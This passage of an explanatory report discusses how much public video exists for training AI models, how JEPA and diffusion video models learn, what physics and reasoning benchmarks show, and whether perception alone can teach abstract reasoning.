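Copies inflate the count too, since each upload of the same clip has its own identifier. The count also includes AI-generated video, which Omdia lists among the causes of YouTube's recent growth. Such video can look like a recording of the world, but it contains only what its generator had already learned, including mistakes about how things move. If much of the growth since 2024 is AI-generated, the newest part of the stock is the least useful to a developer looking for information that existing models lack.

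Lack of viewers is a poor reason to discard a video. The median YouTube video has 41 views, and the least-watched 99% of videos account for only 9% of viewing time, according to Omdia. Zuckerman and McGrady's samples include family birthdays, condominium board meetings and a shot of a living-room window in which a voice announces that it is snowing. They value such footage as a record of ordinary life that no archivist would have thought to keep. It may be useful for training models for the same reason.

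Access is also unequal. *Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube* (2024) reports that YouTube's standard limits on automated queries were too strict for collecting a large dataset, so the researchers had to apply for a special allowance. It also reports that a search for "cats" returned only 597 videos. Google owns YouTube and doesn't face these limits, and an Omdia analyst told Cyprus Mail that YouTube provides the core of the video data for Google's Gemini models. Zuckerman and McGrady mention reports that OpenAI, without Google's access, built its transcription program, Whisper, to turn YouTube videos into training data, which suggests that OpenAI mainly wanted the speech.

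Copyright adds another uncertainty. Epoch AI argues that the law may reduce the quality of available text more than its quantity, because individual authors will struggle to enforce their rights and large publishers will often sell licences. Video would probably be similar, with films and professional documentaries harder to obtain than home recordings. Losing the films might matter less to a model meant to learn how objects behave than losing good books would to a language model.

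Private recordings could be more plentiful than public ones. Epoch AI estimates that WhatsApp voice messages alone total 1 to 10 trillion seconds over ten years, compared with at most 1 trillion seconds of public audio. Developers have no general right to use private recordings, and Villalobos and colleagues doubt that anyone will use private messages at scale, because of legal problems and because competing companies hold them.

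### How much video models have used

Models with disclosed training hours have used very little of the public video stock. Assran and colleagues list about 1.7 million hours of source video, equal to 0.07% of the 2.3 billion hours on YouTube in 2024. Nearly all of it comes from one YouTube collection of 1.6 million hours. *Emu3.5* used 63 million videos averaging six and a half minutes, or about 6.8 million hours, equal to 0.3% of the YouTube total. The model was trained on only part of that footage, because the team kept on average one frame every 3.7 seconds.

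Assran and colleagues also trained V-JEPA 2 on less video than the disclosed hours suggest. They trained it for up to 252,000 steps on batches of 3,072 clips, most of them four seconds long, and drew 18.8% of the clips from the big YouTube collection. Those settings imply that training used fewer than 200,000 of the collection's 1.6 million hours. Another 18.8% of the clips came from Kinetics, a hand-selected collection of human actions with only 614 hours of video.

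They had reason to favour selected footage. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by one percentage point. In a separate comparison, filtering the large YouTube collection from 316 million scenes to 115 million raised it by 1.4 points. The scores were already around 84%, which left limited room for improvement, and extra footage might help more on harder tests. The filter also kept scenes that resembled hand-built collections such as Kinetics, so it favoured the kinds of action that earlier researchers had chosen to film and that the tests covered.

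For now, video seems to be limited less by its volume than by its usefulness, and most of all by the cost of processing it densely. Volume is the easiest of these to increase. About 265,000 security cameras running for a year would record as many hours of video as YouTube held in total in 2024. The world has far more security cameras than that, but most of their footage would show empty corridors and car parks.

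## What models learn from video alone

How much a model learns from an hour of video depends on what it has to predict during training. Generative models learn to produce the missing or future frames, while a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict only an abstract description of them. LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022 and has since promoted it as the better way to learn from video.

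### Why predicting pixels is hard

The obvious way to train a model on video is to show it some frames and score its guess at the next ones pixel by pixel. The trouble is that the future is often open. Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right, and a certain pixel will be white (255) if it goes left and black (0) if it goes right. If training penalises the square of the error, the expected penalty for a guess g is:

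½ × (g − 255)² + ½ × (g − 0)²

This error is smallest at g = 127.5, a grey that the pixel will never be. The same averaging over a whole frame produces a blur. LeCun's example, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, is a camera panning across a room, where nothing in the earlier frames reveals what will come into view. Language models avoid this problem because they can give a probability to every token in a finite vocabulary. A video model can't do the same for frames because nobody can list every possible one.

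Most current video generators avoid the blur by using diffusion. During training, the program mixes a real clip x₀, usually in compressed form, with random noise x₁, and the model learns to work back towards the clip:

xₛ = (1 − s) × x₀ + s × x₁

At s = 1 only noise is left. To make a new video, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step. Different starting noise gives a different video, so the ball rolls left in one and right in another, and is sharp in both.

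The blur is therefore no longer a good argument against generating frames. LeCun's broader complaint still applies: a generator has to deal with every detail of a scene, including unpredictable ones that don't affect what happens next. Assran and colleagues give the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field.

### How JEPA works

V-JEPA 2, the video model from Meta, learns in five steps:

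1. The training program cuts a clip into patches and hides some of them.
2. An encoder, which is a network that turns each patch into a list of numbers called its representation, processes the visible patches.
3. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip. Its representations of the hidden patches are the targets.
4. Another network, the predictor, receives the representations of the visible patches and the positions of the hidden ones, and predicts the targets.
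5. The program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

As a formula, with E for the encoder, Ē for its second copy and P for the predictor:

loss = ‖ P(E(visible patches), positions of hidden patches) − Ē(whole clip) ‖₁

The bars with the small 1 mean that the program adds up the sizes of the differences, number by number, for the hidden patches only.

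If the hidden patches show a cup of tea hitting the floor, a model that predicts pixels has to predict the whole splash, including where each drop lands. A JEPA only has to predict the encoder's representation of those patches. If that representation leaves out where each drop lands, failing to predict the drops does not increase the training loss.

This freedom creates a danger, known as collapse. An encoder that gives the same list of numbers for every patch of every clip makes prediction trivial. The loss falls to zero and the model has learned nothing. To prevent this, V-JEPA 2's training never adjusts the second copy to reduce the loss. After each round, the copy simply moves a little way towards the current encoder:

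new Ē = m × old Ē + (1 − m) × E, with m just below 1

Training therefore cannot lower the loss by moving the targets towards the predictions. This usually works in practice but, as *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) points out, nobody has proved that it must. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* calls such systems "notoriously fragile".

LeVJEPA does away with both the second copy and the predictor. One encoder processes a full clip and several altered crops of it, and training pulls their representations together. On its own, that would also collapse. A second term in the loss, called SIGReg, requires the representations of a batch of clips to be spread out in a bell curve in every direction. The program checks this along randomly chosen directions:

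loss = mismatch between views of the same clip + 0.02 × departure from the bell curve

If every clip had the same representation, the representations would have no spread, which is as far from a bell curve as possible. The second term would then be large, which gives a mathematical guarantee against collapse.

### What V-JEPA 2 and its successors can do

An encoder outputs lists of numbers, called representations, which don't directly show what it has learned, so researchers test it indirectly. They freeze the encoder and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict labels from its representations. The encoder learned from video without labels, but people supply the categories and labelled examples for the probe.

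Tested this way, V-JEPA 2 correctly identified 77.3% of actions in Something-Something v2, a collection of clips of people handling objects, where the answer often depends on how something moves. When it predicted what a person in a kitchen would do next, the right action was among its five best guesses about 40% of the time, a 44% relative improvement on the best earlier model.

Assran and colleagues raised their average score on six recognition tests by 4.0 points, to 88.2%. Extra videos contributed one point, a model three times larger contributed 1.5, and longer training contributed 0.8. The model didn't learn from video alone, since a quarter of its training samples were ImageNet photographs, each repeated for 16 frames.

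The earlier V-JEPA, described in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), did better than large image models on tasks that depend on fine details of motion. Kuhn and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training LeVJEPA on video clips and DINOv2, a leading method for learning from images, on the separate frames of the same clips, with the same amount of computing. LeVJEPA came close to DINOv2 at recognising things by appearance and was nearly twice as accurate on motion. The methods differ in other ways, but since both had the same pictures to learn from, this is good evidence that models learn something from the order of frames that they don't learn from the frames alone.

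LeVJEPA also reduces the computing needed to train on video by discarding most of each clip. It divides 16 frames into 3,136 tokens and drops 95% of them at random, leaving about 157. This raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 33.9% to 47.6%. In experiments on a fifth of a standard collection of action clips, LeVJEPA matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with between 5.6 and 20.8 times less computing. If the saving holds for collections the size of V-JEPA 2's, it would be practical to train on far more of the public video stock. The result also further weakens the case for measuring video data in bytes, since the model learned more from a twentieth of the tokens.

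Another successor, V-JEPA 2.1, produces more detailed representations of the parts of a scene without losing accuracy on the scene as a whole, according to *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026). V-JEPA 2 needed a further stage of training to control a robot, using up to 62 hours of robot recordings that show what each movement leads to. In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) combines the two stages by training a model to predict and act at the same time. The model's success rate was 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, compared with 10.9%. These gains depend on interaction data as well as video.

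### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun left Meta to build world models, which predict how a scene or system will change, at his own company, AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that it had no product or research results at the time. AMI Labs gives the same reason as LeCun for predicting in representation space, and promises to publish openly.

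The research since then has come mostly from LeCun and academic collaborators. Three of the seven people who wrote the LeVJEPA paper list AMI Labs as an affiliation, and its first author works at the German Cancer Research Center. French Tech Journal reports on LeWorldModel, an earlier attempt by LeCun's team to make JEPA training less fragile. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed in October to have shown that a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That result would not by itself show that models can learn things from video that they can't learn from text.

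AMI has been less open about its own systems. Michael Rabbat, a co-founder who also worked on V-JEPA 2, told a conference panel that AMI would talk about its work when it was ready, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. He later said it had no plans to announce products or dates. LeCun told an audience in Paris in July 2026 that AMI's video models can already detect when something impossible happens on screen. The Next Web reported the claim without any scores, but researchers had tested an earlier JEPA for this ability.

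### Do video models learn physical laws?

Psychologists study what babies know about objects by showing them a possible event and an impossible one and timing how long they look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) adapted this method for V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA predicts the representation of upcoming frames, and they measured surprise as the distance between this prediction and the representation of the actual frames. The model gets a pair of videos right if the impossible one produces more surprise, so guessing would score 50%.

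V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes in which, for example, an object passes behind a screen and fails to reappear. It scored 66% and 62% on two other sets, GRASP and InfLevel-lab. It did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape, and poorly on collisions. Models that predict pixels scored close to chance, as did language models that accept video. Even a V-JEPA model trained on one week of video scored above chance.

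LeCun, who worked on the study, can reasonably cite it as evidence for JEPA, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to pixel models. Their surprise scores include every error in predicting shadows and textures, so a model could have learned that objects persist and still fail because these errors mask that knowledge.

IntPhys 2 (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder test by several of the same researchers, uses busier, realistic computer-generated scenes. It tests the understanding that objects persist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and do not pass through each other. People were almost always right, but most models, including those that predict representations, scored about 50%. The ability behind the 98% score on IntPhys therefore works in sparse scenes but largely disappears in cluttered ones.

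Video generators can be tested differently, by scoring how they continue a video. For the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 real events, such as a domino chain falling, twice from each of three angles, for a total of 396 videos. They gave each model the start of a video and compared its continuation with the real one, checking where, when and how much things moved. Because no two takes of a real event are identical, they set 100% at the agreement between the two takes. The best model scored under 30%. Sora, OpenAI's generator, made the most realistic-looking videos but scored near the bottom on physics.

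Scores have risen since. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a system that reached 62.64% in a public Physics-IQ competition. The system had a generator produce several candidate videos and used V-JEPA 2, which does not generate pixels, to steer the generator towards the least surprising. The generator could already produce more plausible futures than it usually did, and V-JEPA 2 could help to pick them out.

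A higher score on everyday events still doesn't reveal whether a model has learned a law or just a great many examples. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators on simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell, so that they knew the exact law behind every frame. They then tested three kinds of new video:

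- **Familiar values.** When the speeds and sizes lay within the training range, the models were almost perfect.
- **New combinations.** When familiar objects appeared together in new ways, variety in training helped. Going from 6 combinations to 60 cut the share of visibly wrong videos from 67% to 10%.
- **Values outside the range.** When balls moved faster or slower than any in training, the models failed, and neither more data nor larger models fixed it.

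Motion at constant speed follows one of the simplest physical laws, and a model that had learned it could predict the motion of a ball faster than those in its training videos. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were instead imitating the closest training example. They found that colour mattered most in this matching, followed by size, speed and then shape. For example, a model trained only on blue balls and red squares would turn a red ball into a square.

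These were fairly small models trained on a toy world. A generator trained on millions of hours of real video has seen balls move at most speeds, so it would fail less often, but for the same reason. This limit closely resembles the imitation ceiling, since the models could not get beyond the range of their examples even though they were not copying people.

A theorem published in May 2026 gives conditions under which a model would do better. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes work by David Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero on LeJEPA, the training method that LeVJEPA later extended to video. They prove that a LeJEPA model can recover the true variables behind what it observes, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation of the axes. Two of the conditions are that the variables follow a bell curve and that the data covers the possible states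 evenly. In a simulation of a robot arm with two joints, a model trained on evenly sampled positions recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. With data from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5.

YouTube videos don't evenly sample the ways an object such as a cup can move, which makes it harder to learn physics from them. People film what interests them, and the footage mostly shows people pursuing goals and objects being used for those goals.

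### Solving puzzles by generating video

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that video generators could become general-purpose systems for vision, as language models did for text. They gave Veo 3, Google's generator, a picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the resulting eight-second video contained the solution. They did this 18,384 times, over 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured. "Zero-shot" means that Veo 3 had no training specific to the task.

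| Task | Veo 3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing edges, best of ten attempts | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Outlining objects, best of ten | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Lining up the right number of animals, at least one success in ten | up to 93% | Veo 2 near chance |
| Solving a 5 × 5 maze, at least one success in ten | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Visual analogies that involve reflection or rotation, one attempt | below 33% | 33% for guessing |

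The results are remarkable for a system built to make film clips, and Veo 2 had come out only about half a year earlier. But the maze figure flatters a single attempt. If every maze were equally hard, 78% after ten attempts would correspond to a success rate of about 14% for each:

1 − (1 − 0.14)¹⁰ ≈ 0.78

The true average is higher if some mazes were easier than others. Making ten attempts is useful for mazes because a program can check whether each path crosses a wall, but many problems have no such check.

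Veo 3's results against other systems are mixed. Nano Banana equalled or beat it on rectangular mazes but failed completely on irregular ones. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text, but worse on 9 × 9 ones. Veo 3 failed to plan how to get a sofa through a small door or show how to fold laundry.

In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more systematically whether video models can reason, using Veo 3 and other generators on twelve kinds of reasoning. The models handled short movements and local detail well, but struggled with long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. Guo and colleagues concluded that the models could not yet reason reliably on their own, but might be useful alongside a model that can. This fits the analogy results, in which Veo 3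 could copy a change of colour or size from one object to another but did worse than chance when the change was a reflection.

Wiedemer and colleagues suggested that when a video generator finds the answer, it works through the problem frame by frame, much as a language model can work through one in writing. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined several openly available diffusion models, which work on all the frames at once and remove noise in steps, and concluded that they work through the problem over those steps instead. At each step, Wang and colleagues displayed the model's current estimate of the finished video. In a maze, the early estimates showed several routes at once, and the wrong ones faded over the later steps. They found this or something similar in 72% of 200 examples.

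Two tests with added noise supported this. Replacing the entire video with noise at one step cut the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing one frame with noise at every step did much less harm. The comparison is uneven, because replacing every frame destroys everything the model has worked out so far, while replacing one lets the model repair the damage from neighbouring frames. The pictures of fading routes are better evidence, but the clearest ones came from a model given extra training on puzzle videos, and the effect was weaker in ordinary generators. The model may have learned to search more from those puzzles than from everyday footage.

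### How much the generators depend on text

Veo 3 learned from text as well as video. According to Google's model card (2025), Gemini models, which had learned largely from human text, captioned its training videos at several levels of detail. Veo learned to connect the word "maze" with a picture of one through language.

Text also affects the results when someone prompts the model. On the symmetry task, which asks for a pattern's mirror image, scores for the best and worst wordings of the same request differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. Asking for a green background instead of a white one raised the score for outlining objects from 0.66 to 0.74. Wiedemer and colleagues attribute this to the abundance of green-screen footage, in which people have already separated the objects from the background.

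A language model rewrites each request to Veo before the video generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model, not the generator, probably solved their Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or a robot navigation task from the picture alone, so the generator probably did solve those.

For problems stated in words, the rewriter may do nearly all the solving. In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) found that Sora 2 answered 92% of a sample of competition mathematics problems correctly. They then tried similar problems on Wan 2.5, another generator, which lets users switch the rewriter off. Wan 2.5's score fell almost to zero without the rewriter.

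Newer world models still take instructions in words. Users of PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, supply an opening scene and a written description of an action, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). The model predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, and then turns the prediction back into video.

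V-JEPA 2 comes much closer to learning from video alone, because its encoder learned without captions. Assran and colleagues later connected the encoder to a language model, and the combined system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. This was the best result for a system of its size, and it contradicted the common view that a video encoder needs language during training to be useful for answering questions. But the encoder could not have understood or answered the questions without the language model.

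So far, video without text has produced models that recognise actions, predict the next few seconds and detect when an object vanishes, at least in simple scenes. Writing conveys these things badly, so video supplies something that text lacks. But training on video alone has not produced a model that states a physical law or reliably applies one outside the range of its examples, and the most impressive puzzle-solving comes from systems trained heavily on captions.

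Training on video has not produced knowledge that people lack. Every test in this section scores a model on something people can already see or work out, and people do better on most of them. The closest to an exception is Veo 3's edge tracing, where the model lost marks for drawing leaves and tyre treads that were in the photographs but that the people who made the answer key had not traced.

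## The argument that perception cannot teach abstract reasoning

Language models and video models both learn by predicting hidden parts of their data, but only language models can prove theorems and write software. One explanation is that perceptual data cannot teach abstract reasoning, which works from definitions and rules rather than from how things look. If this is right, a model could train on every video on YouTube and learn how cups fall without learning any mathematics.

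### Levine's explanation

The best-known version of the argument comes from Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence. In his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), he notes that no model trained to predict video has yet come to understand the world roughly as people do. This is a problem for the theory that the mind may also learn by predicting what comes next, as language models do. The theory is appealing because language models acquire abilities that resemble those of the human mind by this simple method, and scientists generally favour a simple theory that explains a lot. But people learn largely from what they see and do, so if the theory were right, predicting video should give a model a similar understanding.

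Levine suggests that language models took a shortcut. People had already learned about the world and written down what they thought, so a model that predicts their writing well enough ends up with a rough copy of the thinking behind it. Levine calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". A video model can't take the same shortcut because its training data doesn't contain finished thoughts for it to copy.

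Suppose a shopkeeper finds her till ten pounds short and writes, "It was right at noon, so someone gave the wrong change this afternoon." To predict the end of that sentence, a model has to infer the conclusion from the evidence. A camera above the counter would record her moving coins and frowning, but not her reasoning.

In Plato's allegory of the cave, prisoners see the shadows of objects and take them for the objects themselves. Levine describes text as the shadow of human minds and says this explains why language models do so well. Researchers at Meta and New York University use the same allegory to argue for training on more than text. According to The Decoder, they call text a lossy compression of reality and say that language models have learned to describe the shadows without seeing what casts them. Both could be right, since text can show how people think and still leave out most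 of what they see.

Video has disappointed even LeCun, who had focused on it because he believed that a method that could handle video could handle everything. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), he admits that self-supervised learning is much harder from video than from text. *Position* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) likewise contrasts the practical impact of language models with that of video generation, which had mostly served entertainment. Yang, Walker and colleagues still thought video held important physical information that is hard to express in words.

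The disappointing results don't prove that the data is the problem. The video models with disclosed training hours have used less than one per cent of public video, while language models have used a substantial share of the usable text. A fair comparison would need a video model trained with as much computing power as a leading language model.

### What no camera can film

A second part of the argument is that some of the main ideas in mathematics are not visible in any scene. Negation is the simplest of these. A photograph of an empty kitchen counter fits "there is no cat on the counter" and "there is no elephant on the counter" equally well, and someone has to think of the cat before its absence means anything.

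A recording cannot show infinity, because every recording ends. A film of someone counting to a million is consistent with the numbers stopping at a million and one. Necessity is an even harder case. Immanuel Kant argued in the eighteenth century that experience can teach us that something is so, but not that it must be so. Suppose a camera filmed someone tearing the corners off a thousand paper triangles and laying each triangle's three corners side by side to make a straight line. The film would be good evidence that the next triangle's corners will also make a straight line, but it would not show why they have to.

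A proof shows why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. A line through one corner, parallel to the opposite side, makes an angle on each side of that corner, and these equal the triangle's other two angles. Together with the angle at the corner, they form a straight line. The proof doesn't depend on the choice of triangle, so it covers all triangles, including those that nobody will ever draw.

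But text does not contain infinity or necessity either, only a finite number of marks. Training favors learning an idea when understanding it helps a model predict the data. After "no even number above two is prime, and 58 is even", a model that has learned how "no" and "and" work will predict the conclusion better than one that hasn't. Understanding infinity would hardly ever help a model predict the next frame of a kitchen video. It could help with a film of a lecturer at a blackboard, but that film shows writing. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that training on video does very little to encourage abstract reasoning, but not the stronger conclusion, which its supporters sometimes draw, that a model cannot learn abstract reasoning from video.

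Video might provide a first step towards learning negation and necessity. V-JEPA's prediction error, a measure of surprise, rises when an object vanishes, and this is at least something like "not". But surprise comes in degrees, and it cannot separate what is impossible from what is merely absent from the training data. The generator that turned a red ball into a square was applying an accidental pattern in its training data as if it were a law.

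### Where the training effort goes

The third strand is that text contains what people have already picked out as important to them, whereas a video model may put its effort into other details. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine gave the example of a camera pointed out of the window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. To predict the scene, a model could learn how people behave in crowds, or it could learn about ice particles in the clouds. A person could spend decades studying the clouds and never get to the pedestrians.

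A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be. A small video of 256 by 256 pixels at 30 frames a second has about 2 million pixels a second. If camera noise adds one unpredictable bit to each pixel, every second of video contains about 2 million bits of noise. Whether the cook in the video adds salt is a single yes or no, or about one bit in 2 million. In a recipe, a 100-letter sentence carries about 100 bits, using Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter, and the salt is one of them. The noise level is an assumption, but the gap would still be very large if the noise were a hundred times lower.

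Pure noise does less harm than this argument suggests. No adjustment to the model can reduce the error that noise causes, so noise slows training without teaching the model anything false. Texture is a more serious distraction. A model can always get slightly better at predicting wood grain or ripples on water. These fill so much of the picture that each small improvement may reduce the error more than working out why a cook stopped stirring would, so a model of limited size will tend to learn the texture instead.

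Chris Manning, a leading researcher on language processing, made a similar point in Latent Space's *Moonlake* (2026). Words such as "professor" and "condescending" already describe the world at a high level of abstraction, and he thinks that reaching that level from pixels takes orders of magnitude more data and processing. He suggested that a method based on abstractions might need 100,000 times less data. His company, Moonlake, is built on that figure, which is a bet rather than a measurement. He allowed that enough video could eventually solve the problem under certain assumptions.

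JEPA models partly test whether texture and noise are all that prevents a model from learning abstract reasoning from perception, because these models don't have to predict unpredictable detail. If texture and noise were the only obstacle, JEPA models should show some abstract reasoning. They have produced nothing like a proof, and Veo 3 has come closer by solving mazes, even though it has to generate every detail. This suggests that texture and noise are only part of the problem, though Veo 3 also learned from captions, and JEPA models are small and have seen little data.

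Levine's own remedy is to give the model a purpose. Someone who watches sport for a year and then has to play tennis will have wasted much of the year, whereas someone who knows about the tennis in advance will watch for the right things. Similarly, a robot with a task could learn from video by ignoring irrelevant details such as clouds. This is a good reason to expect video to be more useful to a system that acts. But it doesn't address the point about proof, because knowing what to watch for won't teach anyone why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees.

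### Evidence from animals and people

Human history is evidence that a rich sensory stream is not enough to produce mathematics. People had much the same eyes and brains as ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote down a proof. The difference was the stock of ideas and notation that each generation could learn from the last. Animals are weaker evidence. A hawk sees more sharply than any person and does no mathematics, but its brain differs from ours, so the reason may have nothing to do with its sensory data.

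On the other hand, monkeys and babies do seem to perceive number. Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace (1998) trained monkeys to touch pictures in order of how many items they showed, from one to four. The monkeys could then correctly order pairs of larger numbers, up to nine. Véronique Izard and colleagues (2009) found that babies a few days old looked longer at pictures in which the number of objects matched the number of sounds they were hearing. This sense of number is approximate. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke (2000) found that six-month-old infants could tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12.

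A sense of number that appears within days of birth is probably inherited, so it doesn't show that a learner could learn about number from sensory data alone. It also falls far short of arithmetic, which requires telling 8 from 9 as reliably as 8 from 16.

People who are born blind or lose their sight very early show that vision isn't necessary for abstract reasoning. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, lectured on optics and in 1711 became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, a post Isaac Newton had held.

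People can learn a lot about appearances without seeing. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked people born blind and sighted people to sort animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they had simply memorised descriptions. Instead, they seemed to reason from the kind of animal, for example by giving a bat the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

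In a later study, Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but had a similar understanding of how colour works. Both groups thought two bananas were more likely than two cars to be the same colour, and gave similar reasons. Blind participants seem to have learned how colour works from language better than they learned the colours of particular things. This is encouraging for language models, because it is evidence that text can convey the structure of something the reader has never perceived.

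However, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that blind people can also draw on touch and internal sensations. A blind child handles blocks, walks along paths and hears things come closer. Evidence from blind people therefore counts against the need for vision, but not against the need for a body or for senses in general.

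That need is central to grounded cognition, which *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* defines as the study of how concepts get their meaning from being embedded in the senses and other modalities. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez applied a version of this idea to mathematics in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000). They argued that arithmetic extends the experience of collecting objects and moving along a path, and that people understand a set as a kind of container. In their account, people form the idea of infinity by imagining a process that never stops, such as walking forever, and then giving it an end point anyway. This answers the objection that no scene shows infinity, because people build the idea from things they do experience. But animals also gather objects and walk along paths without developing mathematics, so even if Lakoff and Núñez are right about which experiences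 mathematics draws on, it must also require something else.

Brain studies suggest that whatever abstract reasoning requires beyond perception is not simply language. Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene (2016) scanned professional mathematicians while they judged whether spoken statements were true. Advanced mathematics activated regions also involved in number and calculation, but mostly not the language areas. Amalric and colleagues (2018) found the same network in three blind mathematicians, one of them blind from birth. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) add evidence from people who lost most of their language to brain damage but can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems.

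These findings weaken the idea that reasoning is just a use of language. They don't show that people could have learned mathematics without language, because the mathematicians had spent years reading and talking, and the patients had learned arithmetic before their injuries. They also don't show that a machine must separate reasoning from language as the brain does.

### Which concepts language models recover

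Language models let researchers study what a learner without a body can get from text. Xu and colleagues had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 features, using the same instructions that people had received in two earlier surveys. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, were not directly about the senses or movement. Six were about the senses, such as how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it, and five were about actions with different parts of the body.

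The researchers then tested whether a model's ratings were as close to one person's ratings as another person's were. The table gives the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model's ratings were further away.

| | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory (7 features) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
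| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did best on the features furthest from the senses, which fits Levine's view that text mainly conveys what people think. *Language writ large* suggests instead that models without senses do so well because human language on a very large scale has its own constraints that keep their output coherent. The ratings are not enough to show which explanation is correct.

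Xu and colleagues also found that the models trained on images were closer to people on features related to vision. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) single out two of these features, how concrete a word is and how easily people can picture it. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, an earlier version of their study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) reported that the correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings of how easily a word can be pictured rose from 0.26 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-4 tended to improve more on features more closely related to vision.

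Images may not explain all of the improvement. OpenAI has published little about how the two models differ, and GPT-4 also improved on actions with the feet and legs, from 0.38 to 0.58. Gemini was also trained on images, but the table shows no sensory feature on which it matched people.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that ratings by GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images, had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight. They then trained the model further on human ratings of words. On words kept out of that training, the correlation rose above 0.8 for seven of eleven sensory and movement features, though the model had received no new pictures or sensations. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its ratings of English words. But when the training material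 took the form of questions and answers, the ratings barely improved. The model may have learned more about how people fill in rating scales than about what things look or smell like, so a poor score on such tests is weak evidence that a model needs senses.

Ratings also reveal little about how a model uses a concept. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 models abstract nouns and asked for the properties or situations that came to mind. People tend to mention feelings and experiences, while the models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and inner states. Across 293 nouns, the best model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern at only 0.37 on average, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people. Larger models did no better. When the models rated words directly, the best one reached 0.76, against 0.89 for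 people.

The models in that study included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are all good at mathematics. Evidently a model does not have to connect abstract words to experience the way people do to reason with them. Training on more images would not necessarily close the gap either. Chlapanis and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on images brought a model's treatment of concrete words closer to human judgements but made little difference for abstract words.

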